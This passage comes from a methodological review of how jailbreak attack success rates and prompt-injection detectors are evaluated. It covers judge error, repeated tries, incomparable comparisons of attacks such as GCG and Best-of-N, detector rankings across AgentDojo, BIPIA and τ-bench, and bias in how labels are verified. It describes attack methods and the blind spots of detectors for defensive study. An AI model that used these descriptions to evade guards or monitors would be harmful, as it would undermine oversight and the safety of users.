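| F1 if everything is flagged | 0.836 | 0.535 |

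TS-Guard's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719 although its error rates barely changed. Its F1 lead over a rule that flags everything grew from 0.07 to 0.18. The F1 of 0.902 also does not show that the guard flagged more than 40% of the benign steps.

The right unit depends on how an operator uses the guard. If someone reviews every flagged step, per-step error rates are useful. If a single flag ends the task, the operator needs to know the share of benign interactions with at least one false alarm, which neither column gives.

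An attack success rate (ASR) can be calculated per attempt or per goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is usually the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed. If an attacker makes one harmful request in 50 different ways and one of them works, the ASR is 2% per attempt and 100% per goal.

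For a request with success probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

This grows quickly. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

How much repetition raises an ASR also depends on how the probability of compliance varies between requests. Suppose one system has a 20% chance of complying with each harmful request on every try, while another always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. Both have an ASR of 20% on a single try. If one success in 25 tries counts, the first system's ASR rises above 99% and the second's stays at 20%.

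Real systems probably lie between these extremes. When CAISI tried each attack on its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, practically all would have succeeded at least once. The chances must therefore have varied widely, with some close to zero.

Participants in the public competition tried attacks in chats, where they saw the agent's response, and could then submit an attack for a verdict. They probably submitted mostly the attacks that seemed to have worked. If 1,000 chats led to 100 submissions and 30 confirmed successes, the attack success rate would be 3% per chat and 30% per submission.

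The attack success rate (ASR) can also be counted by model, as the share of models with at least one successful attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants, with at least one success against each of the 13 models, so the ASR counted this way is 100%. This is good evidence that all 13 models were vulnerable, but it can't be used to rank them, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

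### The judge

The ASR depends on who decides which attacks succeeded, even when the responses and the unit are the same. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, people rated 45% of the 596 responses harmful by majority vote. The ASR from each of the four judges would be 45% times the judge's recall, divided by its precision.

| Judge | Harmful responses found | Harmless responses counted as harmful | Reported ASR |
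|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 0 | 45% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

A reader who saw only the reported ASRs could mistake these for five models of very different safety. A judge's errors partly cancel in an ASR, because a harmless response counted as harmful offsets a harmful one that the judge missed. Phi-3.5-mini misjudged 136 responses, but its ASR is only nine percentage points too low. An accurate ASR is therefore weak evidence that a judge's individual verdicts are correct.

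These figures may not be typical of current judges. The three general-purpose models are small, and the study didn't tune their instructions, which may explain part of their low recall. The responses also come from a set built to validate HarmBench's classifier.

Judge errors matter most when the true ASR is low. If α is the true ASR, and the judge counts a share TPR of the successful attacks and a share FPR of the failed ones, then Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

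$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

HarmBench's classifier had a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 16% on the 596 responses. With the same error rates, a system with a true ASR of 1% would have a measured ASR of about 17%. Most failed attacks end in plain refusals, which are easier to judge than many of these responses, so the FPR on such a system would probably be lower. But even an FPR of 2% would give a measured ASR of about 3%.

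Beyer and colleagues warn that repeated attempts make this worse, because each failed attempt is another opportunity for a false success. With an FPR of 2% and independent errors, 50 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 64% of the time. Errors on similar responses are probably not independent, so the real figure may be lower.

The formula also shows why two systems need more than the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which both systems have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

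| | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Some evidence suggests that real judges err differently on different models and attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with the StrongReject judge on more than five million responses. Their ASRs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models, and the gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral model. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was wrong, but at least one must have treated some models differently from others.

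In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under several attacks. They tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. Accuracy was often close to 50%. When attackers sent harmful requests undisguised, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from Gemma 27B.

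Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that StrongReject had already flagged as harmful. This was reasonable because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. But the selection removes the cases that judges find easy, so their conclusion that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests is too strong.

Suppose StrongReject flags 100 of 1,000 responses as harmful, 50 of them wrongly, and misses no harmful ones. A second judge that always agreed with StrongReject would be right on 95% of all responses but only 50% of the flagged ones. A judge with accuracy near 50% in the study could therefore be much more accurate across all responses.

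The study is better evidence about false successes. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses StrongReject flagged as harmful, or 22% (the paper's text attaches its percentages to the wrong groups). This share depends on which attacks and models supplied the responses, so it isn't an estimate of StrongReject's precision in general. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR before a correction for judge precision and the lowest after it.

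Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some harmful behaviours they agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Schwinn and colleagues also propose a benchmark of the 41 behaviours on which the judges did best, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This makes the verdicts more reliable but changes the mix of requests, so an ASR on those 41 behaviours may not hold for behaviours that are harder to judge.

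### Comparing two attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make and how often, and under what conditions they attack. Two ASRs can then support a claim about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions:

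- Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one.
- Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its own probability accurately. This requires prompts that represent the intended requests and a judge that applies the intended definition of success.

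The pooled attack success rates of Systems 1 and 2 aren't comparable because they average over different mixes of requests. Standardising both rates to the same mix makes them comparable.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply their conditions to published results from Huang and colleagues, who compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with an older one, GCG. Generation Exploitation varies a model's text-generation settings, while GCG adds an optimised string to the prompt. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

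The two figures aren't comparable because Huang and colleagues gave Generation Exploitation many more chances to succeed than GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 responses, and checked whether that one was a success. For GCG, they optimised the string over 500 steps but generated only one response, with the final string. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, for example by testing 392 of the strings from its 500 steps.

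Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by generating 49 responses per prompt at each setting for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The ASR on a single try stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the ASR for the best of 49 tries rose as the settings made the output more random. Much of some settings' apparent advantage therefore came from counting the best of many tries.

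A larger study by Chu and colleagues has a similar problem because it gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but the plain requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times on Llama 2 7B, they got an ASR of 0.83. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the small gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, but the result suggests that many of the jailbreaks were no better than repeating the plain request.

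Measurement validity is harder to assess in Huang and colleagues' comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG. They used one judge for both attacks, but its error rates may still differ between them. The scoring model that picked the best response was trained on the same kind of data as the judge, so it may have tended to pick harmless responses that the judge would count as successes. Any such errors would raise the ASR of Generation Exploitation more than that of GCG, so the comparison doesn't establish which attack is stronger.

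The prompts can also fail the validity condition. Chu and colleagues reported ASRs above 0.80 for prompts about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a sign that the models broke OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in that category and found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Including such prompts raises a pooled ASR even if the model behaves as its developer intends.

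Attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable even when the attack, the model and the number of tries match. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, character filtering and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and was 47% without one. Many of the differences that papers present as progress are no larger than these.

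In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied a system with a guard in front of the model. They found that the guard's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what text the guard received.

Researchers can rarely correct a flawed comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) from published totals. To recalculate an ASR with a different mix, unit or number of attempts, they need the result of every attempt and its prompt, model and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs didn't contain enough detail.

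## Does a score on one attack dataset predict the score on another?

A detector's detection rate on one attack dataset is a poor predictor of its rate on another, at least in the studies published in 2026. False-alarm rates are somewhat more predictable across datasets. The reasons are harder to establish because two datasets usually differ in several ways at once: the form of the inputs, the kind of attack, the origin of the labels, and how much of the data the detector saw in training.

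### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu ran fifteen released detectors and two prompted general-purpose models on AgentDojo, BIPIA and τ-bench. τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline and contains no attacks. Liu added them by appending instructions from InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents, to the product name, a field that an outsider could plausibly write. The labels for AgentDojo and τ-bench came from differential replay.

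Liu compared TPRs at 1% FPR, with a separate threshold for each dataset. PIGuard had the highest TPR on BIPIA, 95.1%, but caught only 2.1% of the injections on AgentDojo, where it ranked thirteenth of fifteen. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 95% intervals are 93.1% to 96.1% on BIPIA and 0% to 4.4% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.83.

Liu compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that fall in the same order on two datasets minus the share that fall in opposite order. It ranges from −1 to 1. Of the 105 pairs formed by 15 detectors, 53 are in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 are in opposite order, for a correlation of 0.01. The correlation is 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Prismor, a small language model fine-tuned as a detector, caught 72.2% of injections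 on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

Removing PIGuard raises the correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo only to 0.12, so its odd results are not the main reason the correlation is low. But fifteen detectors, several from the same makers, are too few to measure a rank correlation precisely, so the value of 0.28 is compatible with no relation and also with a fairly strong one.

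Detectors' false-positive rates on clean tool outputs had a correlation of 0.67 between two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The detectors' ranks were more consistent than their rates. Prismor, for example, flagged 6.5% of clean outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. False-positive rates on ordinary text were poor predictors of those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

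The correlations for false positives and for detection aren't quite comparable. The FPRs use each detector's default threshold, while the TPRs use a threshold that Liu reset on each dataset to give a 1% FPR. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the injections on AgentDojo and 93% on BIPIA, a much smaller gap than at 1% FPR. Some of the instability in detection rates therefore comes from differences in how detectors score each dataset's benign items.

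### Pooling the four sets of injections

Liu reports the results for each dataset separately. Merging them would produce a misleading winner. There are four sets of injected items because Liu built a second AgentDojo set with five other attack templates. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for six of the detectors, with the number of injections in each column heading. The last two columns are calculated from these rates and counts.

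| Detector | AgentDojo, 3 templates (432) | AgentDojo, 5 other templates (720) | τ-bench (584) | BIPIA (2,435) | Pooled | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 64% | 39% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 60% | 77% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 53% | 50% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 37% | 63% |
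| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 35% | 54% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 26% | 43% |

Horizon-Labs beats PIGuard by a wide margin on three of the four sets, but PIGuard has the higher pooled TPR because BIPIA supplies 58% of the injections. Among all fifteen detectors, PIGuard ranks first by pooled TPR and seventh by macro average.

That 58% depends on Liu's arbitrary choice to insert four randomly drawn attack strings into each clean BIPIA document. With three per document, BIPIA would have supplied about 1,830 injections instead of 2,435, and Horizon-Labs would have led 63% to 59%.

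The macro average also involves an arbitrary choice, because it counts AgentDojo twice. If each of the two AgentDojo sets gets half weight, PIGuard's average rises to 51% and Horizon-Labs's falls to 74%. Both averages also assume that an operator can set a separate threshold for each dataset.

### What PIGuard saw in training

PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. These were whole emails, tables and coding answers, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. It also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

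The 95.1% TPR covers only attacks from the test half, whose strings PIGuard had never seen. When Liu also counted attacks from the training half, the TPR rose only to 97.9%, so memorised attack strings explain little of PIGuard's success on BIPIA. But PIGuard had seen the same kinds of document with similar attacks inserted in the same way, and some of the same emails.

InjecAgent allows a cleaner comparison. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, where all the injected outputs have the same form, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of outputs containing one of the other nine. Liu concludes that training on an attack's text doesn't help when the surrounding input is unfamiliar. The result rules out a large benefit, but the nine attacks appear in only about 85 outputs,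 so the data would still fit a benefit of up to about 8 points. The nine may also be easier to detect.

Other studies infer training overlap from a drop in performance, which is weaker evidence. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts. It treats this as evidence of memorisation and of a failure to generalise to newer attacks. A difference in the task seems at least as likely an explanation, because ProtectAI v2 is designed to detect injections and JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI v2 also caught none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, although AdvBench is older than the detector.

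*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and found a performance drop of 57.2% on newly written prompts. Training overlap could explain the drop, as the paper suggests, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

It may be impossible to avoid overlap completely with public data. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product and its competitors, argues that BIPIA and similar datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern foundation model. Pretraining on a text is a weaker form of exposure than training on its label, and release dates sometimes settle the question. One of the two general-purpose models in Liu's test, Llama 3.1 8B, has training data that ends six months before AgentDojo appeared. It caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections at 1% FPR,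 so it must have done so without memorising them. (The interval is wide, 27% to 75%, because a few high-scoring benign outputs determine the threshold.)

### Leaving one dataset out

An audit like Liu's requires published training data. Researchers who train their own detector can instead choose its training data. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, they train on every dataset but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been the test set once. Fomin took the method from research on domain generalisation.

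The usual alternative is cross-validation, which splits the merged items at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and got a pooled AUC of 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. For three other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

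A cross-validated AUC of 0.996 on these datasets is less impressive than it sounds. The published sizes and base rates imply that a classifier that only recognised which dataset each item came from, and scored the item by that dataset's share of attacks, would have a pooled AUC of about 0.97. Giving every item the most common label in its dataset would be correct for 90% of items.

A classifier can also easily tell the datasets apart. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the source of an item, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the benchmark's 18 sources. Fomin merges two of these sources for the main results. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations.

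The accuracies on individual datasets are more informative than the pooled AUC, which mostly compares attacks from one dataset with benign items from another. Six datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on them with and without training data from the same source.

| Dataset | Same source in training | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
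| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different items. The deepset test split has only 116 prompts, so its 2.5-point gap is about three prompts. The larger gaps are still clear.

The jayavibhav result shows that recognising datasets can't be the whole explanation. Half of the dataset's items are attacks, so knowing that an item comes from it gives only about 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 94.5% accuracy on jayavibhav when the dataset was in training, so it had learned to separate attacks from benign items within it. Much of what it had learned was useless on other datasets, or at least could not be learned from the other sixteen.

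Fomin then looked for the features responsible for the gap. A feature counts as a shortcut if its weight in the classifier falls by more than half when some dataset is missing from training. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most important autoencoder features (28%) were shortcuts, though stricter or looser cut-offs give anything from 14% to 56%. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

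Seven attempts to repair the classifier also failed, changing the overall score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the categories of attack, and training the classifier against an adversary that predicts the dataset.

In the worst of the seven, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some of the information that identifies an attack, which would explain why it is hard to remove the dataset information and keep the attack information.

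Leave-one-dataset-out scores are sensitive to small choices in the detector. On InjecAgent, the classifier caught 98.9% of attacks with activations from Llama 3.1 8B and none with those from Qwen 3.5 2B. On LLMail, reading the activations at the last position of the whole prompt instead of the end of the user's message lowered accuracy from 71% to 29%. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes similar variation between two jailbreak detection methods. Over twelve transfers from one dataset to another, the newer method was on average 1.59 points more accurate than the older one, but it scored higher on only eight of the twelve, once by 9.59 points.

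The result also depends on which datasets the benchmark contains, as Fomin acknowledges. If two datasets come from similar methods, leaving one out of training still leaves a similar one in. For example, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench together was 71.1% when Fomin left them out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. A collection that looks nothing like real traffic can also make a detector seem worse or better than it would be in use.

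Fomin also points out that the method doesn't measure how well a detector handles attackers who adapt to it. The method also can't test an already released detector, because it requires training a new one for every dataset.

### Keeping one threshold across datasets

An operator usually chooses a threshold once and keeps it. Biswas imitated this by setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in the deepset collection and keeping that threshold for other data. The test covered what Biswas calls five shifts, although one is the deepset collection itself. The cells give TPR and FPR (only FPR for NotInject).

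| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, prompts typed by a user | 45%, 1% | 47%, 1% | 16%, 1% | 69%, 1% |
| BIPIA, harmful content | 35%, 40% | 78%, 15% | 10%, 3% | 53%, 0.1% |
| BIPIA, hijacking | 31%, 40% | 31%, 15% | 3%, 3% | 20%, 0.1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 86%, 1% | 99%, 17% | 92%, 20% | 92%, 9% |
| NotInject | FPR 46% | FPR 19% | FPR 13% | FPR 3% |

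Thresholds set for a 1% FPR produced FPRs from 0.1% to 46% on other data. The thresholds are imprecise, because 1% of deepset's 399 benign prompts is only about four prompts, but that can't explain an FPR of 46%.

The rise in FPR also makes some of the TPRs look better than they are. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) caught 78% of the harmful-content attacks in BIPIA, more than on deepset, but it also flagged 15% of the benign documents. When Biswas reset its threshold to give a 1% FPR on those documents, it caught 32% of the attacks.

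A new threshold helps only if the detector's scores still rank attacks above benign items. On the hijacking attacks, ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42, and with a threshold reset for BIPIA it caught under 1% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.91 on the same attacks and flagged almost no benign documents, so its TPR was 20% mainly because its threshold was too high for this data. Readers can't tell poor ranking from a badly set threshold using the TPR alone, but they can if they also have the AUC and FPR for the same dataset.

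Fomin's results suggest that a single good threshold may not exist. The best threshold for the activation classifier ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that adds benign prompts about security topics, reports that a detector can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and still block many legitimate questions. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on difficult benign prompts from outside sources.

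Biswas also shows how pooling attacks with benign items hides a detector's overconfidence. Expected calibration error groups items by score and measures how far the average score in each group is from the true share of attacks. For Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on BIPIA's harmful-content attacks, the error was 0.062 over all items but 0.907 over the attacks alone. The detector gave most of the attacks scores near zero, but the benign documents also scored near zero. Because attacks make up only 7% of the items, the pooled error was small (7% of 0.907 is about 0.06).

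The study uses only one collection of host documents for its indirect attacks and always puts the attack at the end. With other attacks from the same benchmark, the ranking of two detectors can reverse. On Liu's version of BIPIA, the 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 31.7% of injections at 1% FPR, and the 86M version caught 10.4%. On the hijacking attacks that Biswas selected, at the same FPR, the 22M version caught none and the 86M version caught 4%.

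### Input form, attack type and labels

The clearest evidence that input form matters comes from Biswas, who kept the instructions fixed and changed only their surroundings. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding hijacking instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside a document. Ordinary prose around an attack can hide it from this detector, and the added length doesn't explain the drop. The instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text, but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding.

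For Prompt Guard 2 (86M), by contrast, the content of the attack mattered more than the input form. Harmless-sounding instructions scored 0.001 alone and 0.005 in a document, while instructions with harmful wording scored 0.105 and 0.072. Biswas labels the experiment exploratory, but its design suits this question better than comparing two benchmarks, because it changes one thing at a time.

Liu ran a similar test of formatting. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs and keeping only the values lowered PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold, but raised its TPR at 1% FPR only from 2.1% to 3.0%. The field names are therefore not the main reason AgentDojo is so hard for PIGuard.

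Liu concludes more broadly that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this well. Its makers trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, and it leads on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks' attacks and the five most relevant training sources. But Liu could audit only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, which also differ in size, age and architecture. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the rankings differ.

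Attack type is a plausible alternative explanation for the gap between BIPIA and AgentDojo. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes instructions to do an unrelated harmless task, and PIGuard caught 93% of those while no other detector caught more than 39%. Prismor's results also fit this explanation. It did well on AgentDojo's blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions and badly on the other two benchmarks, whose attacks are less explicit.

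Small changes to the attack seem to matter less. AgentDojo's two sets of injections use the same tasks and attack goals but different templates, and the published TPRs on the two sets have a rank correlation of 0.85. The templates partly overlap, since two of the five in the second set are variants of one in the first.

The broad category of an attack dataset is a poor guide to a detector's score on it. On datasets left out of training, Fomin's classifier scored 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, both made up of harmful requests, and 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA, both made up of indirect injections. Training on other datasets from the same category helped with harmful requests but hardly at all with indirect injections, where accuracy was 62.3% with them and 61.6% without. On LLMail, accuracy was 9.9 points higher without the other injection datasets.

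*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares families of detectors on different test data. Transformer-based detectors did best on familiar data and on the main test with unfamiliar data, but a simple word-based classifier remained competitive on a set of injections with difficult benign examples. How the detectors compare therefore depends on the test data even when one team trains them all, although the design doesn't show which property of the data is responsible.

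To separate the effects of input form and attack type, someone would have to test each type of attack in each form of input, for instance by planting BIPIA's attacks in AgentDojo's tool outputs and AgentDojo's attacks in BIPIA's emails. Liu's τ-bench set is a partial step, but it introduces new attacks and new tool outputs together.

None of these designs can isolate the effect of the labels. The labelling method hardly varies in Liu's study, because every label records whether someone inserted an attack, so label errors are unlikely to explain why the benchmarks disagree. The studies do differ in what they count as an attack. Biswas dropped the BIPIA instructions that ask for something harmless, such as a book recommendation, because a detector is arguably right to let them pass. Liu kept the harmless tasks and counted a miss whenever a detector let one pass.

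The labels in Fomin's benchmark come from 17 datasets by different makers, and a classifier that follows one maker's definition of an attack will appear to fail on another's labels. The 25-point drop on jayavibhav could be partly due to a disagreement about what counts as an attack. Testing this would require relabeling a sample of items from every dataset by one rule.

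## How is an independently labelled subset drawn and used to correct scores?

Relabelling a whole attack dataset by hand usually costs too much, but a few hundred well-chosen items can be enough. A researcher can score a detector directly on the new labels, or use them to measure a judge's error rates and correct the attack success rate that the judge produced for the whole dataset. Both results depend on how the researcher picked the items.

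### Drawing and labelling the sample

The following procedure works for most attack datasets:

1. Define the label in writing, including borderline cases such as translations, and try the definition on a few items outside the sample.
2. Split each dataset into bands by detector score, draw items at random from every band, and record the share taken from each.
3. Show annotators only the item. Hide the detector's score, the judge's verdict and the original label.
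4. Have at least two people label each item without seeing each other's answers.
5. Settle disagreements before anyone compares the labels with the detector.
6. Keep items that remain in dispute as a category of their own.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did most of this to check WildGuard, a guard model they used to judge whether a response was a refusal. They tried their written guide on 100 responses and added three rulings to it. Two authors then labelled each response independently, without knowing which model had written it or how WildGuard had classified it. They resolved their disagreements before comparing their labels with WildGuard's. After the first audit, they still had to add another line to the guide to cover harmful answers that help only a little.

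Hiding the verdicts matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study of models that recommend items missing from a shop's catalogue, displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls annotators towards it.

The labels also depend on what annotators are asked. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) asked medical crowd workers whether the existing diagnosis of a skin image was clearly wrong, and notes that asking people to label images afresh gives markedly different results. Fresh labels are better for testing a detector, because an annotator who overturns only clear errors will leave doubtful labels in place, and those may be the ones that match the detector's output.

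Disagreements between annotators can be awkward to handle. For *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges, two annotators labelled 200 responses. They disagreed on 29, and one of them couldn't judge another 7. The final labels followed one designated annotator on the 29 disagreements, so one person decided the label for about one response in seven.

It is more informative to calculate the score twice, counting the disputed items first as benign and then as harmful. In C-SafeQA, the Chinese dataset that Yang and colleagues labelled with a panel of models and experts, 465 responses remained disputed. The share of unsafe responses is 18.8% if we count the disputed responses as safe and 20.0% if we count them as unsafe, so the disputes make little difference there.

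### Verification bias

If annotators label only the items a detector flagged, they can't find the attacks it missed, so its TPR comes out at 100%. Also labelling a few unflagged items reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors are more likely to order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive.

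The correction weights each labelled item by one divided by its probability of selection. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighting to programs that search health records for patients with a given condition. In the paper's design, doctors review every patient the program flags and a random sample of the rest.

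The detector from the first worked example flags 125 of 1,000 items, 80 of them attacks, and misses 20 attacks among the other 875. Annotators label all 125 flagged items and a random fifth of the unflagged ones. That fifth will contain four attacks on average.

| | Items | Labelled | Attacks found | Weight | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 125 | 125 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 875 | 175 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

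Without weights, the TPR is 80/84, or 95%. With weights, it is 80/100, or 80%, which is correct. The annotators find 45 benign items among the flagged items and 171 among the unflagged ones, so the FPR is 21% without weights and the correct 5% with them.

The same weights work for AUC. If attack *i* has score $s_i$ and weight $w_i$, and benign item *j* has score $s_j$ and weight $w_j$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, I(s_i > s_j)}{\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j},$$

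where *I* is 1 if the attack scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

A heart study shows how large the bias can get. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Among those 471, the scan was positive for 195 of the 200 patients with disease (a TPR of 97.5%) and 232 of the 271 healthy patients (an FPR of 86%).

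About 53% of all patients had a positive scan, so doctors verified roughly 30% of the positives and 3.5% of the negatives. Weighting by these shares lowers the TPR to about 82% and the FPR to about 41%. This assumes that doctors chose which patients to verify based only on the scan result and not, say, on symptoms. A researcher who draws items at random doesn't need that assumption, because they know the selection probabilities.

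Weights remove the bias, but the corrected scores are still uncertain. In the heart data, the number of missed cases is estimated from five sick patients among the 44 verified negatives. In the detector example, it is estimated from four attacks, and the formulas from Tang and colleagues give a 95% interval for the TPR of about 63% to 91%.

Sampling by score band can make the estimate more precise. Suppose 16 of the 20 missed attacks are among the 175 unflagged items with the highest scores. If annotators label 175 unflagged items, half from this band and half from the other 700, the standard error of the estimated number of missed attacks falls from about 8.8 to 6.5. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, sampling by risk improved precision when the missed cases were concentrated in some bands, but helped little when the risk score predicted them poorly.

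Oversampling hard cases can also make a judge look worse than it is. In the first audit by Chang and colleagues, WildGuard and a second judge disagreed on 40% of the 1,200 responses. WildGuard matched the human labels on 75.8% of the audited responses, or 88.0% after weighting. *Jev-as-a-Reward* needed strong weights for the same reason, since refusals made up 94.5% of one part of its pool and substantive responses made up the rest.

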